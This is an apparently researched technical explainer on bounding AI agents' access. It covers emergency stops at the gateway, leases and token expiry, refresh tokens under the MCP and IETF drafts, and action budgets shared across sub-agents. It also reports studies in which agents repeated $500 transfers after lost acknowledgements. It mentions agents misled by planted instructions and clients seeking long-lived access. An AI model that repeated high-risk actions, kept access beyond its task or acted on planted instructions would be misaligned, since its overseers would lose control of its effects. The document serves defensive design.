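An engineer normally revokes an agent's grant through the issuer. If the issuer has failed, she can't do this, but the agent may still be able to work. AWS explains that one of its emergency routes still works when the company's login system fails, because the service being accessed checks callers against a list it stores locally. This helps an engineer who is locked out of her normal account, but an agent on such a list would also keep its access during the outage.

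The stop control therefore needs to sit where the agent's requests arrive. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory experiments and has an emergency stop. The stop ends the agent's permission to act alone, refuses further submissions and prevents the agent from waking up to continue until a person releases the stop. In the build example, the equivalent would be a switch on the gateway that relays the agent's requests, and the login for that switch wouldn't depend on the issuer.

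Brucker and Petritsch also allow emergency levels that remove rights instead of adding them. An organisation could use both kinds at once, so that declaring an emergency widens the on-call engineer's access and limits the agents to read-only access.

Stopping the agent may leave its work half done. The engineer then needs to see what it changed and reverse it, for example by deleting a branch or restoring the previous version on staging. Her emergency access has to cover every system the agent can change, and she must be able to read its logs while the issuer is down.

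### A hard case: losing push access during an outage

Suppose customers can't log in to the developer's live service, and the build agent is preparing the fix at 2 a.m. It has edited the two files and the tests have passed. At minute 20 its push credential expires, and the issuer failed in the same outage and can't renew it. The on-call engineer would need 15 minutes to get to her laptop and another 10 to fetch the emergency credential and read the change.

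| Response | When the fix reaches the repository | If the agent is wrong or deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and wait | When the issuer recovers | Nothing changes |
| An engineer breaks the glass | After about 25 minutes | She may notice before pushing |
| Narrow emergency grant | Within a minute | The repository gains an unwanted branch |

Refusing access does little harm if the issuer recovers in five minutes, but AWS's guidance gives an example of a login system that is down for four hours. When the system refuses access, the agent should still save its work and alert the engineer.

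If she uses the emergency credential, she should push the change herself, because handing the credential to the agent would give it far more than the push access it lost. She can also question the agent's account of the outage, and reviewers can ask her about the change the next day.

For the third option, the team would write a grant in advance and store it at the gateway, since the issuer can't supply one during the outage. It might allow one push, to a new branch of this repository, while the monitoring service reports that logins are failing. The risk is low, but the grant would save the engineer a few minutes at most. Pushing a branch doesn't restore the service, and the plan lets the agent deploy only to staging, so customers must still wait for her.

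Permission to return the live service to its previous release would help more. If the latest release caused the outage, customers could log in again before the engineer was awake. But an attacker who can cause an outage could use this permission to bring back a release with a known security flaw. The team would have to exclude releases it had replaced for security reasons and leave those rollbacks to the engineer.

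## Time limits and short-lived credentials

A time limit is the most common end condition, and the idea comes from research on shared files. Computers on a network often keep their own copies of a file to avoid fetching it from the server for every read. Before the server changes the file, it has to send each computer a request to discard its copy and wait for a reply. A crashed computer can't reply, so the change could be delayed forever. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed that the server attach a lease to each copy, giving the holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". If the lease lasts ten seconds, the server waits at most ten seconds for a crashed computer and then makes the change.

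In access control, a lease is a grant that ends automatically at a set limit unless the issuer renews it. Access ordinarily has to be actively removed, and the removal can fail. For example, Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management tries for 30 days to remove a group's only active owner. A lease needs no removal step, so safety doesn't depend on anyone remembering to remove access.

Leases also make it easier to recover from a crash. Gray and Cheriton's server can safely lose its whole list of leases if it keeps a record of the longest term it granted and waits that long before accepting changes. Similarly, if all of an issuer's tokens expire within an hour, none issued before a crash will still work an hour after it, even if the issuer has lost all its records. Tokens with no expiry date would still work however long the issuer waited.

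### How a credential expires

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short blocks of text that the issuer signs. One field holds the time of issue and another, named "exp", holds the time of expiry, both in seconds since the start of 1970. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, give an example with a lifetime of

1686536586 − 1686536226 = 360 seconds.

Some tokens contain a signed expiry time. The server that receives one checks the signature and then compares the expiry time with its own clock. An agent can't extend its access by editing the expiry time, because the signature would no longer match. The server doesn't need to contact the issuer, so the limit holds even if the issuer is down. Other tokens are random strings, and the server looks up when they expire.

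Several kinds of credential work this way, with very different lifetimes.

| Credential | What the holder can do with it | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token | Send requests to a service | 15 minutes to an hour |
| OAuth refresh token | Obtain new access tokens | Days, months or no limit |
| AWS temporary role credentials | Whatever the role permits in a cloud account | 15 minutes to 12 hours |
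| GitHub installation token | Work in repositories where the owner has installed an app | One hour |
| Workload identity document | Prove which program is running | Short, with automatic replacement |
| Transaction token | Carry one request through an organisation's internal services | Minutes or less |

The range for access tokens comes from Arcade.dev, which sells software for connecting agents to tools. GitHub fixes the lifetime of its installation tokens, so the build agent's software can't request a two-minute one. But it can request a token limited to one repository and the permissions it needs.

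Transaction tokens are for requests that pass through several services inside one organisation. In the build example, the agent might send its deployment request to a gateway along with an access token. The gateway exchanges the access token for a transaction token that describes this deployment, and the services behind the gateway check the transaction token. A thief who copies the transaction token from one of those services can reuse it only briefly and only for the purpose written into it.

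The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has tightened its guidance on transaction tokens. Its July 2025 draft (IETF, 2025) suggested a lifetime on the order of minutes, such as five minutes. The July 2026 draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues calls for "minutes or less", but still lets a transaction token outlive the access token it was exchanged for if the issuer's policy allows. A gateway that exchanges an access token with ten seconds left could therefore receive a six-minute transaction token, and the services behind the gateway would accept requests for almost six minutes after the access token had expired.

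### Short tokens and long grants

The expiry date on an access token can come long before the end of the grant. OAuth clients, the programs that use the tokens, often receive a refresh token as well, and they exchange it for new access tokens without involving the user. Suppose the build agent has five-minute access tokens and a refresh token that lasts a year. It can obtain

12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120

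access tokens in a row. This is standing privilege, although no single access token lasts longer than five minutes.

Short-lived tokens help if a thief copies one from a log, because the copy soon stops working. They don't help if the thief takes the refresh token. They also don't help if a planted instruction misleads the agent, because the agent's software will keep renewing its access.

OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting", according to the IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026). The draft proposes separating the user's authorization from the tokens that carry it. The user or the issuer decides how long the authorization lasts, and no refresh token or access token may outlast it, so using a refresh token to get new access tokens can't extend the authorization.

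Watson advises against letting a refresh token outlive the authorization, even if the issuer checks both expiry dates at every exchange, because a bug in the check could give the client access after the user's permission had ended. Watson also proposes that the issuer report how long the authorization has left, so that the client can ask the user to renew it in time.

For agents, the authorization is called the grant. A short-lived access token isn't enough to limit push access to two minutes if the agent has a refresh token, because it can use that to get another access token. The team must either limit the grant itself to two minutes or make sure that the agent has no refresh token for it.

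### What current standards ask of agents

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that issuers keep access tokens short-lived but does not specify how long they should last. The recommendation, in *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), uses the word "SHOULD", which in standards language means issuers may depart from it for good reason. Issuers of one-hour and two-minute tokens could both reasonably claim to follow it.

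The rule on refresh tokens is stricter for public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, such as an app on a user's own computer. Issuers must replace these clients' refresh tokens with each use, a practice called rotation. If a thief and the agent both hold a copy of a token, one of them will eventually present it after the issuer has replaced it, which reveals the theft. Rotation doesn't shorten the grant, because the agent can keep exchanging each refresh token for a new one.

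Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets the issuer refuse to grant a refresh token. The proposal behind this rule treats a request for one as a sign that the client wants long-lived access, rather than as something the tool requires. It also warns that a malicious client could claim to support refresh tokens to obtain such access. Under this rule, an issuer could give a refresh token to an agent with a week's work and deny one to the build agent.

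The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol also makes it easier for an agent to keep old permissions. It recommends that a client request each new permission together with all those it requested before, so that the client doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. In the build example, the agent would request read access at the start, read and push access at minute 20, and read, push and deploy access at minute 22. If each token lasts an hour, the last request moves the end of push access from minute 80 to minute 82, although the agent finished pushing at minute 22.

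This behaviour suits a person who opens an app and gradually uses more of its features. When an agent follows a step-by-step plan, however, each step's permissions carry over to all the later steps. The team could avoid this by having the agent's software request a separate token for each step. Watson describes a similar arrangement, in which a client holds a short-lived token for financial data and a longer-lived one for basic user information. Using separate tokens means more tokens to manage and possibly more prompts for the user.

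The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, presents these changes as support for long-running tasks that need more permissions as they go. Arcade.dev, which contributed the guidance on refresh tokens, says some clients never requested one, so a tool that worked during a demonstration failed the next morning. Both needs are real, but a client that reconnects silently can also keep its access after the task is done.

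These IETF drafts have no separate rule for how long an agent's credentials last. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards for OAuth and software identity to agents instead of defining a new protocol. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. For now, the organisation that runs the issuer has to choose how many minutes a credential lasts.

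### The first credential

The build agent needs a credential to prove its identity to the issuer before it can receive a short-lived push token. If a developer puts a permanent key in the agent's configuration file for this purpose, every short-lived token depends on a secret that never expires. GitHub apps have this weakness because they obtain their one-hour tokens by signing requests with a private key that has no expiry date. Anyone who copies the key can obtain new tokens until the app's owner deletes it.

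Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. The usual answer is to separate proof of identity from permission to act:

1. The organisation's computing platform starts the agent's program on a machine it controls.
2. An identity service on the platform examines the running program and gives it a short-lived document that identifies it.
3. The agent's software sends this document to the issuer and requests push access.
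4. The issuer checks the document, the approved plan and the organisation's policy, and then returns a push token.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, gives SPIFFE as an example of such a system. SPIFFE is a standard format for identifying a piece of running software, called a workload. A companion program, SPIRE, issues the identity documents and replaces them automatically, so the agent never needs a permanent secret.

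In step 4, the issuer must check that the approved plan calls for a push. If it gave a push token to any program with a valid identity document, the document would be as powerful as a permanent key. An identity check alone would not stop an agent that has read a planted instruction from getting a token, because the agent's identity is still genuine.

The method still depends on some long-lived trust in the platform, which has a key for signing identity documents. An attacker who controls the platform can impersonate any program on it. But the organisation can guard one platform more easily than a secret key in every agent's configuration. The method is also harder to use between companies because, as South points out, an outside service can't inspect the platform and so has less reason to trust its reports of what is running there.

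Some agents need an identity that lasts for weeks. South describes an agent that prepares for a new employee's arrival by ordering equipment, creating her account and enrolling her in benefits. A token tied to one user's login session would expire long before the work was finished. South recommends giving such an agent a durable identity of its own, but warns that anyone who stole it could act across several company systems for a long time. The organisation can reduce this risk by keeping the agent's permissions brief even though its identity is durable. The agent might receive permission for a few minutes to order a laptop on the first day, and again for a few minutes two weeks later to enrol the employee in benefits.

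### Choosing the limit

If a build agent finishes its task in two minutes, a 60-minute token leaves it with push access for another 58 minutes, enough for 580 calls at ten a minute. A shorter limit reduces this excess time but is more likely to interrupt a task that takes longer than expected.

Suppose the team's agents carry out five tasks, which need write access for different lengths of time: tagging a release (1 minute), pushing a branch (2 minutes), merging two branches (4 minutes), updating a library (9 minutes) and converting a database (38 minutes). The team sets the same time limit for all five tasks and doesn't allow renewal.

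| Limit | Unused minutes, all five tasks | Tasks cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 246 | None |
| 10 minutes | 24 | Database |
| 5 minutes | 8 | Database, library |
| 3 minutes | 3 | Database, library, merge |

Shortening the time limit from 60 minutes to 10 removes 222 unused minutes and interrupts one task. Shortening it from 5 minutes to 3 also interrupts one more task, but removes only 5 unused minutes.

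The best limit depends on how much harm an interruption does. Let dᵢ be the time that task i needs, and suppose the team considers one interrupted task as bad as K unused minutes. The cost of a limit L is then

cost(L) = Σ max(0, L − dᵢ) + K × (number of tasks with dᵢ > L).

Of the four limits in the table, 3 minutes is best if K is below 5, 5 minutes if K is between 5 and 16, 10 minutes if K is between 16 and 222, and 60 minutes if K is above 222. The team can therefore reject the 60-minute limit without knowing K precisely, unless an interruption would be very harmful.

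K should also vary with the permission. An unused minute of access is more dangerous on the live service than on staging, so the live service has a lower K and a shorter best limit.

Setting a separate limit for each task works better than using a single limit for all of them. If the database task gets 45 minutes and the other four get 10 minutes each, a total of 31 minutes goes unused and no task is cut off. The team needs a reasonable estimate of how long each task will take. It can base estimates for routine work on records of earlier runs, but an agent searching for an unfamiliar bug may take five minutes or an hour.

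Short limits also mean more requests to the issuer, though the extra load is usually small. Gray and Cheriton calculated the equivalent load for their file server. If a computer reads a file R times a second and its lease is usable for t seconds, it contacts the server once for every

1 + Rt

reads. They measured 0.864 reads a second on their own system, so with a ten-second lease the computer contacted the server about once in every 9.6 reads. This cut the traffic for keeping copies up to date to about a tenth of what it was without leases. Even a lease that never expired would have reduced the server's total traffic by only another 4 percent or so.

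The same formula applies to an agent that requests a new token after the old one expires. With five-minute tokens and ten calls a minute, the agent contacts the issuer about once every 51 calls. The load on the issuer is therefore not a good enough reason to prefer one-hour tokens.

### When minutes are too long

Time limits are easy to understand, and any server with a clock can enforce them. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose tokens that a user signs for a particular agent and that a service can check by itself. They acknowledge that cancelling a token early is extremely hard or even impossible if services check it entirely offline, so an offline token needs a short life. In most cases they would accept the delay of an online check because it makes cancellation easier (see "Revocation and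 credentials left behind"). The expiry date is still a useful backstop when that check is unavailable.

South objects that time-based expiry is "ill-suited for high-velocity agents". In South's example, a marketing analyst asks an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will attract the most clicks. The agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. At 200 calls in ten seconds, even a two-minute token would allow 2,400 calls.

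Shortening the limit to a few seconds wouldn't solve this, because time also passes between calls. A language model may take 20 seconds to produce its next call, and a test run may take eight minutes. A limit long enough for these pauses also gives a fast agent time for hundreds of calls.

A server can reduce the number of calls a grant allows by capping their rate. With a cap of r calls a minute, a grant that lasts L minutes allows at most r × L calls. At ten a minute, the two-minute push grant allows 20 calls instead of 2,400. That is still 18 more than the build plan needs, and one harmful push may be enough to do damage. South suggests limiting the number of operations directly (see "Limits on the number of actions").

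The objection is strongest when the agent itself misuses its access, because it can do the damage in the first few seconds. A time limit protects better against a thief finding a token in an old log, or against access that everyone has forgotten. Those risks grow over hours and months, so a limit of minutes removes most of them.

### Renewal and idle timeouts

Renewal lets a team use short limits without interrupting long tasks. Suppose the five tasks run on five-minute leases, and the issuer renews each lease while its task is still in progress. All five tasks finish, with eight renewals, seven of them for the database conversion, and a total of 11 minutes unused. However, the issuer must be available throughout, because the database conversion stops if the issuer fails for more than five minutes.

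An issuer can also end access simply by not renewing it. In one of Gray and Cheriton's designs, the server regularly renews the leases on widely shared files for all computers at once. To change a file, the server leaves that file's lease out of the next round and waits for the old one to expire. An issuer can likewise stop renewing an agent's lease when the user cancels the plan, without having to reach the agent or the service that accepts its token.

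This works only if the issuer checks whether the task still needs the access. Gray and Cheriton noticed that a computer that renews its leases in advance will keep doing so even when nobody is using the files. An agent's software can do the same after the task is finished or while the agent is stuck in a loop. A renewal request therefore shows that the software is still running, which is weak evidence that the task needs more time.

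An idle timeout ends access that the holder has stopped using. Watson gives an example in which a user authorizes an app for ten days, and the app must exchange its refresh token at least once every seven days. The token's expiry is then

min(last exchange + 7 days, start + 10 days).

If the app exchanges the token on day 2, the new deadline is day 9. If it exchanges it on day 7, the deadline is day 10, because the user's authorization ends then. If it waits until day 8 for its first exchange, it is too late, even though the authorization has two days left.

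Without the ten-day maximum, an app or a thief with its token could keep access forever by exchanging the token every week. The idle timeout also depends on token exchanges, which may have little to do with whether the agent is working. If the build agent's software refreshes its tokens on a schedule, the access never counts as idle, even if the agent hasn't pushed anything for a month. For agents, the idle timeout should restart only when the agent uses the permission, and a fixed maximum should still apply.

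### Clock error

Time limits depend on accurate clocks. In Gray and Cheriton's system, the server and the holder each measure the lease on their own clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may change a file while the holder is still using its old copy. The opposite errors only add some traffic, because the holder gives up its lease too early.

With a signed token, the agent's clock doesn't affect security, since the agent doesn't decide whether the token is valid. The clocks that count belong to the issuer, which writes the expiry time, and to the service that checks it. Many services also accept tokens for a short time after expiry, so that small clock differences don't cause failures. If the issuer's clock is a seconds ahead of the true time, the service's clock is b seconds ahead and the service allows g extra seconds, a token with a stated lifetime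 L really lasts

L + a − b + g.

If the issuer's clock is 20 seconds fast, the service's clock is 10 seconds slow and the service accepts tokens for a minute after they expire, a token works for 90 seconds too long. That adds 2.5 percent to the life of a one-hour token but 75 percent to the life of a two-minute token. A team that shortens its token lifetimes to a few minutes should therefore reduce the extra minute too.

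Gray and Cheriton point out that if the lease states a duration instead of a time of day, the clocks only have to run at nearly the same speed and don't have to show the same time. A gateway that relays the build agent's requests could do this by starting its own two-minute timer when it receives the grant.

Delays also use up a short lease. Gray and Cheriton calculate the holder's usable term by subtracting the delivery time and an allowance for clock error from the stated term. If the two deductions together are longer than the stated term, the lease creates work for the server and does nothing for the holder. For an agent, the model's thinking time can be the largest delay. A 30-second token that arrives before the model has chosen its call may have only ten seconds left when the request is ready, so the agent's software should obtain the token after the model chooses.

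### When access expires halfway through a change

Some tasks are safe to interrupt. If the build agent loses read access at minute 3, it has changed nothing and can continue later. The database conversion is riskier to interrupt because it can leave the tables in two different formats.

The agent's software can reduce this risk by checking the time before each part of the change. Suppose the database has 19 tables, each takes two minutes to convert, and the grant lasts ten minutes. The software starts a table only if at least three minutes remain. It starts tables at minutes 0, 2, 4 and 6, and stops at minute 8, with four tables converted and none left partly converted. Converting the whole database takes five grants. Between grants, the application must be able to read both formats. If it can't, the team should approve a single longer grant or use a method that applies the whole change at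 once.

The software must also request renewal before the old credential expires. Under Tulshibagwale and colleagues' draft, the issuer can replace a transaction token with a longer-lasting one while the original is valid, but must refuse once it has expired. In MCP, a server returns an error for an expired token, and the client may then have to ask the user for approval again. If the token expires at night, the database could stay half converted until morning.

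Surapani and colleagues note that a system may request new authorization in the middle of a task without reconstructing what the access was for. A prompt to "renew database access" gives the user little basis for a decision. A better prompt would show that the agent has converted 12 of the 19 tables in the approved plan and needs an estimated 14 more minutes. These figures should come from the database or the issuer's log, not from the agent.

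The user can respond to a request away from her computer. South describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends the request to her phone while the agent continues with other work. But when requests are frequent, people again stop reading them, and Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests also encourage people to choose broad options that remember the approval. If a time limit is so short that people must renew access often, they can therefore end up granting it for longer than the team intended.

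The team can also prepare in case nobody renews the grant. Before the conversion begins, the issuer could approve a separate, narrower grant that allows the agent only to restore tables from the backup it made at the start. This second grant would expire at its own fixed time, perhaps 15 minutes after the main one. An attacker who misled the agent could use it to undo the conversion and waste the team's time, but not to put new data into the database.

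## Limits on the number of actions

An action budget counts protected actions, meaning those the agent needs a grant to perform, such as pushing a branch or making a payment. With a budget of one push, the build agent keeps its permission until it has pushed, whether that takes two minutes or twenty, and then loses it at once, so working faster doesn't let it push more often.

### What to count

A team can count model turns, tool calls or protected effects. A turn is one response from the language model and may include several tool calls. A protected effect is a lasting change outside the agent's workspace, such as a new branch in the shared repository.

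Suppose the build agent often opens several files in one turn, one of its two calls in the push step only lists branches, and three of its four calls in the deployment step only check progress. The number of turns, the number of calls and the number of calls that change something would then differ widely.

| Step | Model turns | Tool calls | Protected effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the repository | 5 | 14 | 0 |
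| 2. Edit two files | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 3. Run tests | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4. Push a branch | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5. Deploy to staging | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 40 | 2 |

A limit on turns caps what the team pays for the model's output and stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. It does little to limit permissions, because the agent can request ten pushes in one turn.

A limit of 40 tool calls counts reading a file the same as deploying to staging. It can stop harmless work: an agent whose first fix fails might need 20 more calls to edit and test again, and run out before it can push the fix. The limit can also allow harmful work, since an agent with push access could use all 40 calls to push. Even a single call can have several effects, such as running a script that pushes ten branches.

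A budget of two protected effects stays the same however often the agent tests its fix. But some component has to recognise the effects. The code-hosting service can count new branches, while the agent's software may detect only a command. Wei and Xiong propose that each service's operator sign a list of the effects that a call can have, so that a checker can compare them with the grant before allowing the call. The checker will miss any effect that the list omits.

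Reading may need a separate limit, because an agent can copy a whole customer database without changing anything. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, has separate budgets for model calls, tool calls and bytes read or written, among other things. These budgets limit how much permitted work an agent can do but don't authorize any of it. A budget of one push likewise needs a separate rule about which branch the agent may push.

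### Late revocation and fast agents

South recommends limiting the number of executions because revocation may be delayed. Some tokens let an agent make a copy with narrower permissions for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer, and the sub-agent can make further copies. If the user then withdraws the main agent's access, there is no clear way to cancel all the copies immediately. A fixed limit on executions would keep the damage "predictably bounded" in the meantime.

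Suppose a misled agent makes v calls a second and revocation takes d seconds to arrive. If the agent's grant has only a time limit, and more than d seconds remain, the agent can make v × d calls before revocation arrives. At 20 calls a second and a 30-second delay, that is 600 calls. A grant limited to n calls allows at most n, however fast the agent works and however late the revocation is.

This limits the number of actions but not their size. If the worst action that the grant permits does harm h, the most that n actions can do is

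total harm ≤ n × h.

h is usually small for a push to a new branch, because the developer can delete the branch. If an agent has permission to delete repositories, h may be the loss of the whole project, which the agent can cause with a budget of one action. South's advertising agent could also transfer all the money in one call.

A budget therefore has to come with limits on what each action can do. Wei and Xiong's grants can cap an amount, for instance at $50, as well as the number of uses. Wei and Xiong also sort effects by whether someone can reverse them. An agent may have ongoing permission for reads and reversible writes, but payments, disclosures and physical actions require fresh human approval.

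South's argument also depends on who counts the uses. A token can't keep a reliable count of its own uses, because its holder can copy it. If four services accept the same one-use token and each keeps its own count, the agent can use the token four times. To prevent this, the services would have to check a shared record, which could also show that the user had revoked the grant. A budget is most useful against late revocation when one service counts every use. For example, the code-hosting service could enforce a limit of one push even if it lost contact with the issuer.

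### Consumable and single-use credentials

In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (2007), Bowers, Bauer and colleagues described credentials that work only a limited number of times. They were installing a system at Carnegie Mellon University that let people unlock doors with their smartphones, and wanted someone to be able to give a visitor permission to open an office only once.

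The visitor's phone has to prove that it may open the door, using digitally signed statements from the people who control access. Anyone can copy a signed statement, so each consumable credential names a ratifier, a server that must approve every use:

1. The phone asks to open the door. The door's computer replies with the statement that the phone must prove, which contains a number used only for this request.
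2. The phone assembles a proof from its credentials and sends it to the ratifier.
3. The ratifier checks that the credential has a use left, records the use and signs an approval for this proof only.
4. The phone sends the proof and the approval to the door's computer, which checks both and opens the door.

The visitor can't use the approval again the next day, because the door's computer will ask for a proof with a different number.

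Bowers and colleagues chose to count a use when the phone has a complete proof but hasn't yet presented it. They also considered counting each attempt to build a proof, but the phone may try many combinations of credentials before it finds a proof that works, so failed attempts would use up credentials. If a use were counted later, when the door's computer checks the proof, nobody could tell whether a proof was valid just by examining it.

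Some requests use up several credentials with different ratifiers. A person buying a cinema ticket, for example, shouldn't lose her money if the last seat sells while she is paying. The ratifiers therefore follow a protocol that ensures either all of them record a use or none does. The number of messages grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers, but Bowers and colleagues expected a typical request to involve at most two consumable credentials.

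A single-use credential has the smallest possible budget, one action. If the build agent's push token works only once, a thief who finds it in a log after the push can't use it. A thief who gets it before the push can use it once, but the agent's own push then fails, which may alert the team. In *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning tracked single-use certificates in a database that their file system checked on every file access. The database added no significant overhead, so a central count need not slow access.

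### A lease with a budget instead of a deadline

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a lease for agents whose tools, memory or tasks may change while they hold a grant. Five fields determine how much the agent may do. For the push step, they could be:

| Field | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | g | Fix the failing build |
| Phase | p | Push the fix |
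| Resources | R | One new branch in the project's repository |
| Effect types | E | Create a branch |
| Budget of protected actions | τ | 1 |

The lease also belongs to a grant context, which records the agent's state when the grant was made, the kinds of change the grant may survive, and the kinds of lease sub-agents may receive. If the agent gains a network tool and the context doesn't allow that change, a monitor outside the agent suspends the grant, even if the budget is unspent.

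A lease is "fresh" if nobody has revoked or suspended it and the monitor has allowed fewer than τ protected actions under it. The budget τ can be infinite, in which case the lease never runs out. Zhang and Zhang use a count instead of a deadline for mathematical simplicity, not because they found it safer. They note that a team could use both a count and a deadline without affecting their results.

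Within one grant context, a lease L′ is no larger than a lease L, written L′ ⪯ L, if

g′ ⊑ g, p′ ⊑ p, R′ ⊆ R, E′ ⊆ E and τ′ ≤ τ,

where ⊑ means "is the same as or part of". A lease for one push to a branch is smaller than a lease for three pushes to that branch. But a lease for one push to any branch and a lease for three pushes to one branch have no order, because each allows something that the other doesn't.

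The monitor combines two leases by keeping only the goals, phases, resources and effect types they share, and the smaller of their two budgets. The user sets a ceiling at the start, and the monitor combines each proposed lease with this ceiling to keep the agent within it. The agent can move to a smaller lease at any time. It needs evidence, such as passing tests, to move to a larger one, but no evidence can raise the ceiling.

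Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't produce an effect outside the resources and effect types that the user granted. The proof assumes that the monitor checks every protected action and doesn't underestimate what the agent can do. The proof covers which effects are possible, but not how many times they happen.

The order on leases doesn't limit the total number of actions either. A sub-agent's lease must be no larger than its parent's, but the rule compares each sub-agent with the parent separately. If the parent may push once, the rule allows two sub-agents to each receive a lease for one push.

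Zhang and Zhang haven't tested their design on working agents. They propose measuring how often grants stay in force after a change, agents then exceed their original limits, harmless changes suspend a grant, and users must authorize an agent again. These measurements wouldn't show whether a budget limits damage better than a deadline. The monitor can check the budget and resources mechanically, but deciding whether an action serves the goal requires judgement, so the monitor may block useful work.

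### Sharing one budget

Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to buy one item. The agent recruits two sub-agents and permits each to buy one. Neither sub-agent exceeds its own limit, but the user may receive two items.

When both sub-agents use the same count, the system still has to check the count and reserve a purchase in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise, sub-agent A could see that one purchase remains, and sub-agent B could see the same number before A buys anything. Both would then go ahead and exceed the limit.

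Wei and Xiong keep a shared record in which the following must always hold for a budget of B:

reserved + completed ≤ B.

With a budget of 1, the record starts at 0 + 0. When A reserves the purchase, it becomes 1 + 0. B's request would bring the total to 2, so the system refuses it. If A's purchase succeeds, the record becomes 0 + 1 and the budget is used up. If the shop confirms that the purchase failed, the record returns to 0 + 0 and B can try.

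Wei and Xiong prove that completed purchases can't exceed the budget, no matter how many sub-agents make requests or when. They assume that the record is available and that services report outcomes honestly. If the system can't reach the record, it must refuse the purchase.

This protects the budget of a single task. An attacker who splits one goal into ten tasks, each with a budget of B purchases, can obtain 10B purchases in total. Wei and Xiong therefore suggest a second budget that covers all of a user's tasks. The issuer then has to keep more records and becomes more important to protect. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds", which limit the combined effect of separately permitted actions, as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

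### When nobody knows whether the purchase happened

Suppose A sends its purchase request and receives no reply. The request may have been lost, or the shop may have completed the purchase and the reply was lost. If A tries again, it could buy a second item. Returning the reservation to the budget carries the same risk, because B could then use it to buy one.

Wei and Xiong count the reservation as spent until the shop confirms what happened. *Agent libOS* applies a similar rule to computing resources. It reserves the most that an operation could use, releases the reservation if the operation definitely never started, and counts the full amount as used if the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement. Both rules keep the agent within its budget, but a lost request can use up the budget without buying anything.

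A safe retry needs an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same each time the software attempts the same action. If the shop supports such keys, it recognises the second request as a repeat and doesn't sell another item. An ordinary program can resend its original request with the same key, but an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. Zhou and Zhang point out that it might change the details, split the order or switch to another tool, and the new request would then lack the original key.

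### Counting across new tokens

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents repeat actions in this way. In their example, a user confirms one transfer of $500. The issuer supplies a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent asks again, receives a new single-use token and transfers another $500, so it has used one confirmation for two transfers even though each token worked only once.

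Their system, CapLease, attaches the budget to the confirmation instead of the token:

1. The issuer identifies the action by its user, operation, full details and target, and links it to the user's confirmation. If the agent asks again, the issuer finds the existing record and doesn't create a new budget.
2. Before the agent's software contacts the bank, CapLease changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" in one indivisible step and creates an idempotency key. Only one request can make this change.
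3. The software sends the transfer with the key. When the bank returns a matching receipt, CapLease marks the record "committed".
4. If the software crashes before the receipt arrives, it resumes the prepared transfer with the same key.

If the user wants a second $500 transfer, she confirms it separately, which creates a new record. A sub-agent's permission uses or reserves part of its parent's budget, which closes the gap in Zhang and Zhang's order.

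Xu and colleagues tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions. They created four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran each combination three times, which gave

3 × 282 × 4 × 3 = 10,152 runs.

The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8 percent.

| What went wrong | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|
| The acknowledgement was lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
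| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated or restarted | 24% |

The researchers caused these failures deliberately, so agents would repeat actions much less often when services work normally. But the result shows that repeats are a common response to uncertainty, since the rate was between 36 and 44 percent for every model family.

A system that tracked only used tokens issued a new token for every repeated request. In a separate test of 282 workflows, four earlier security systems for agents allowed a new permission every time. CapLease and an ordinary server ledger with the same records and rules allowed none. A team can therefore get this protection by keeping better records, without adopting a new kind of token. CapLease added an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action.

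CapLease also produced no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted its processes. This depended on the receiving service recognising the idempotency key. With a service that didn't, some actions took effect twice. CapLease can limit how many times it allows a transfer to start, but the bank has to recognise a retry to avoid making the same transfer twice.

A system that limits the number of actions has to recognise when two differently written requests mean the same thing. In a test of 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share of pairs that the system missed from 13.9 to 0.9 percent. The rules didn't wrongly match any of another 324 pairs, in which the two calls had different effects. But the system depends on correct descriptions of the tools. When researchers marked tools with side effects as read-only, 97 percent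 of 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe action.

Refusing a repeated action can leave the agent unable to finish its work. On 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 without structured feedback on why CapLease refused an action. They completed 37 with that feedback, and 55 with help making a new plan based on the reason.

### An unused budget never expires

An action budget ends a grant only if the agent uses it up. Suppose the tests fail in the build example and the developer fixes the code herself. The agent never pushes, so its permission for one push is still valid a year later. Under Zhang and Zhang's rules, the lease stays fresh indefinitely unless someone revokes or suspends it, although the check on the task's phase might still block a push.

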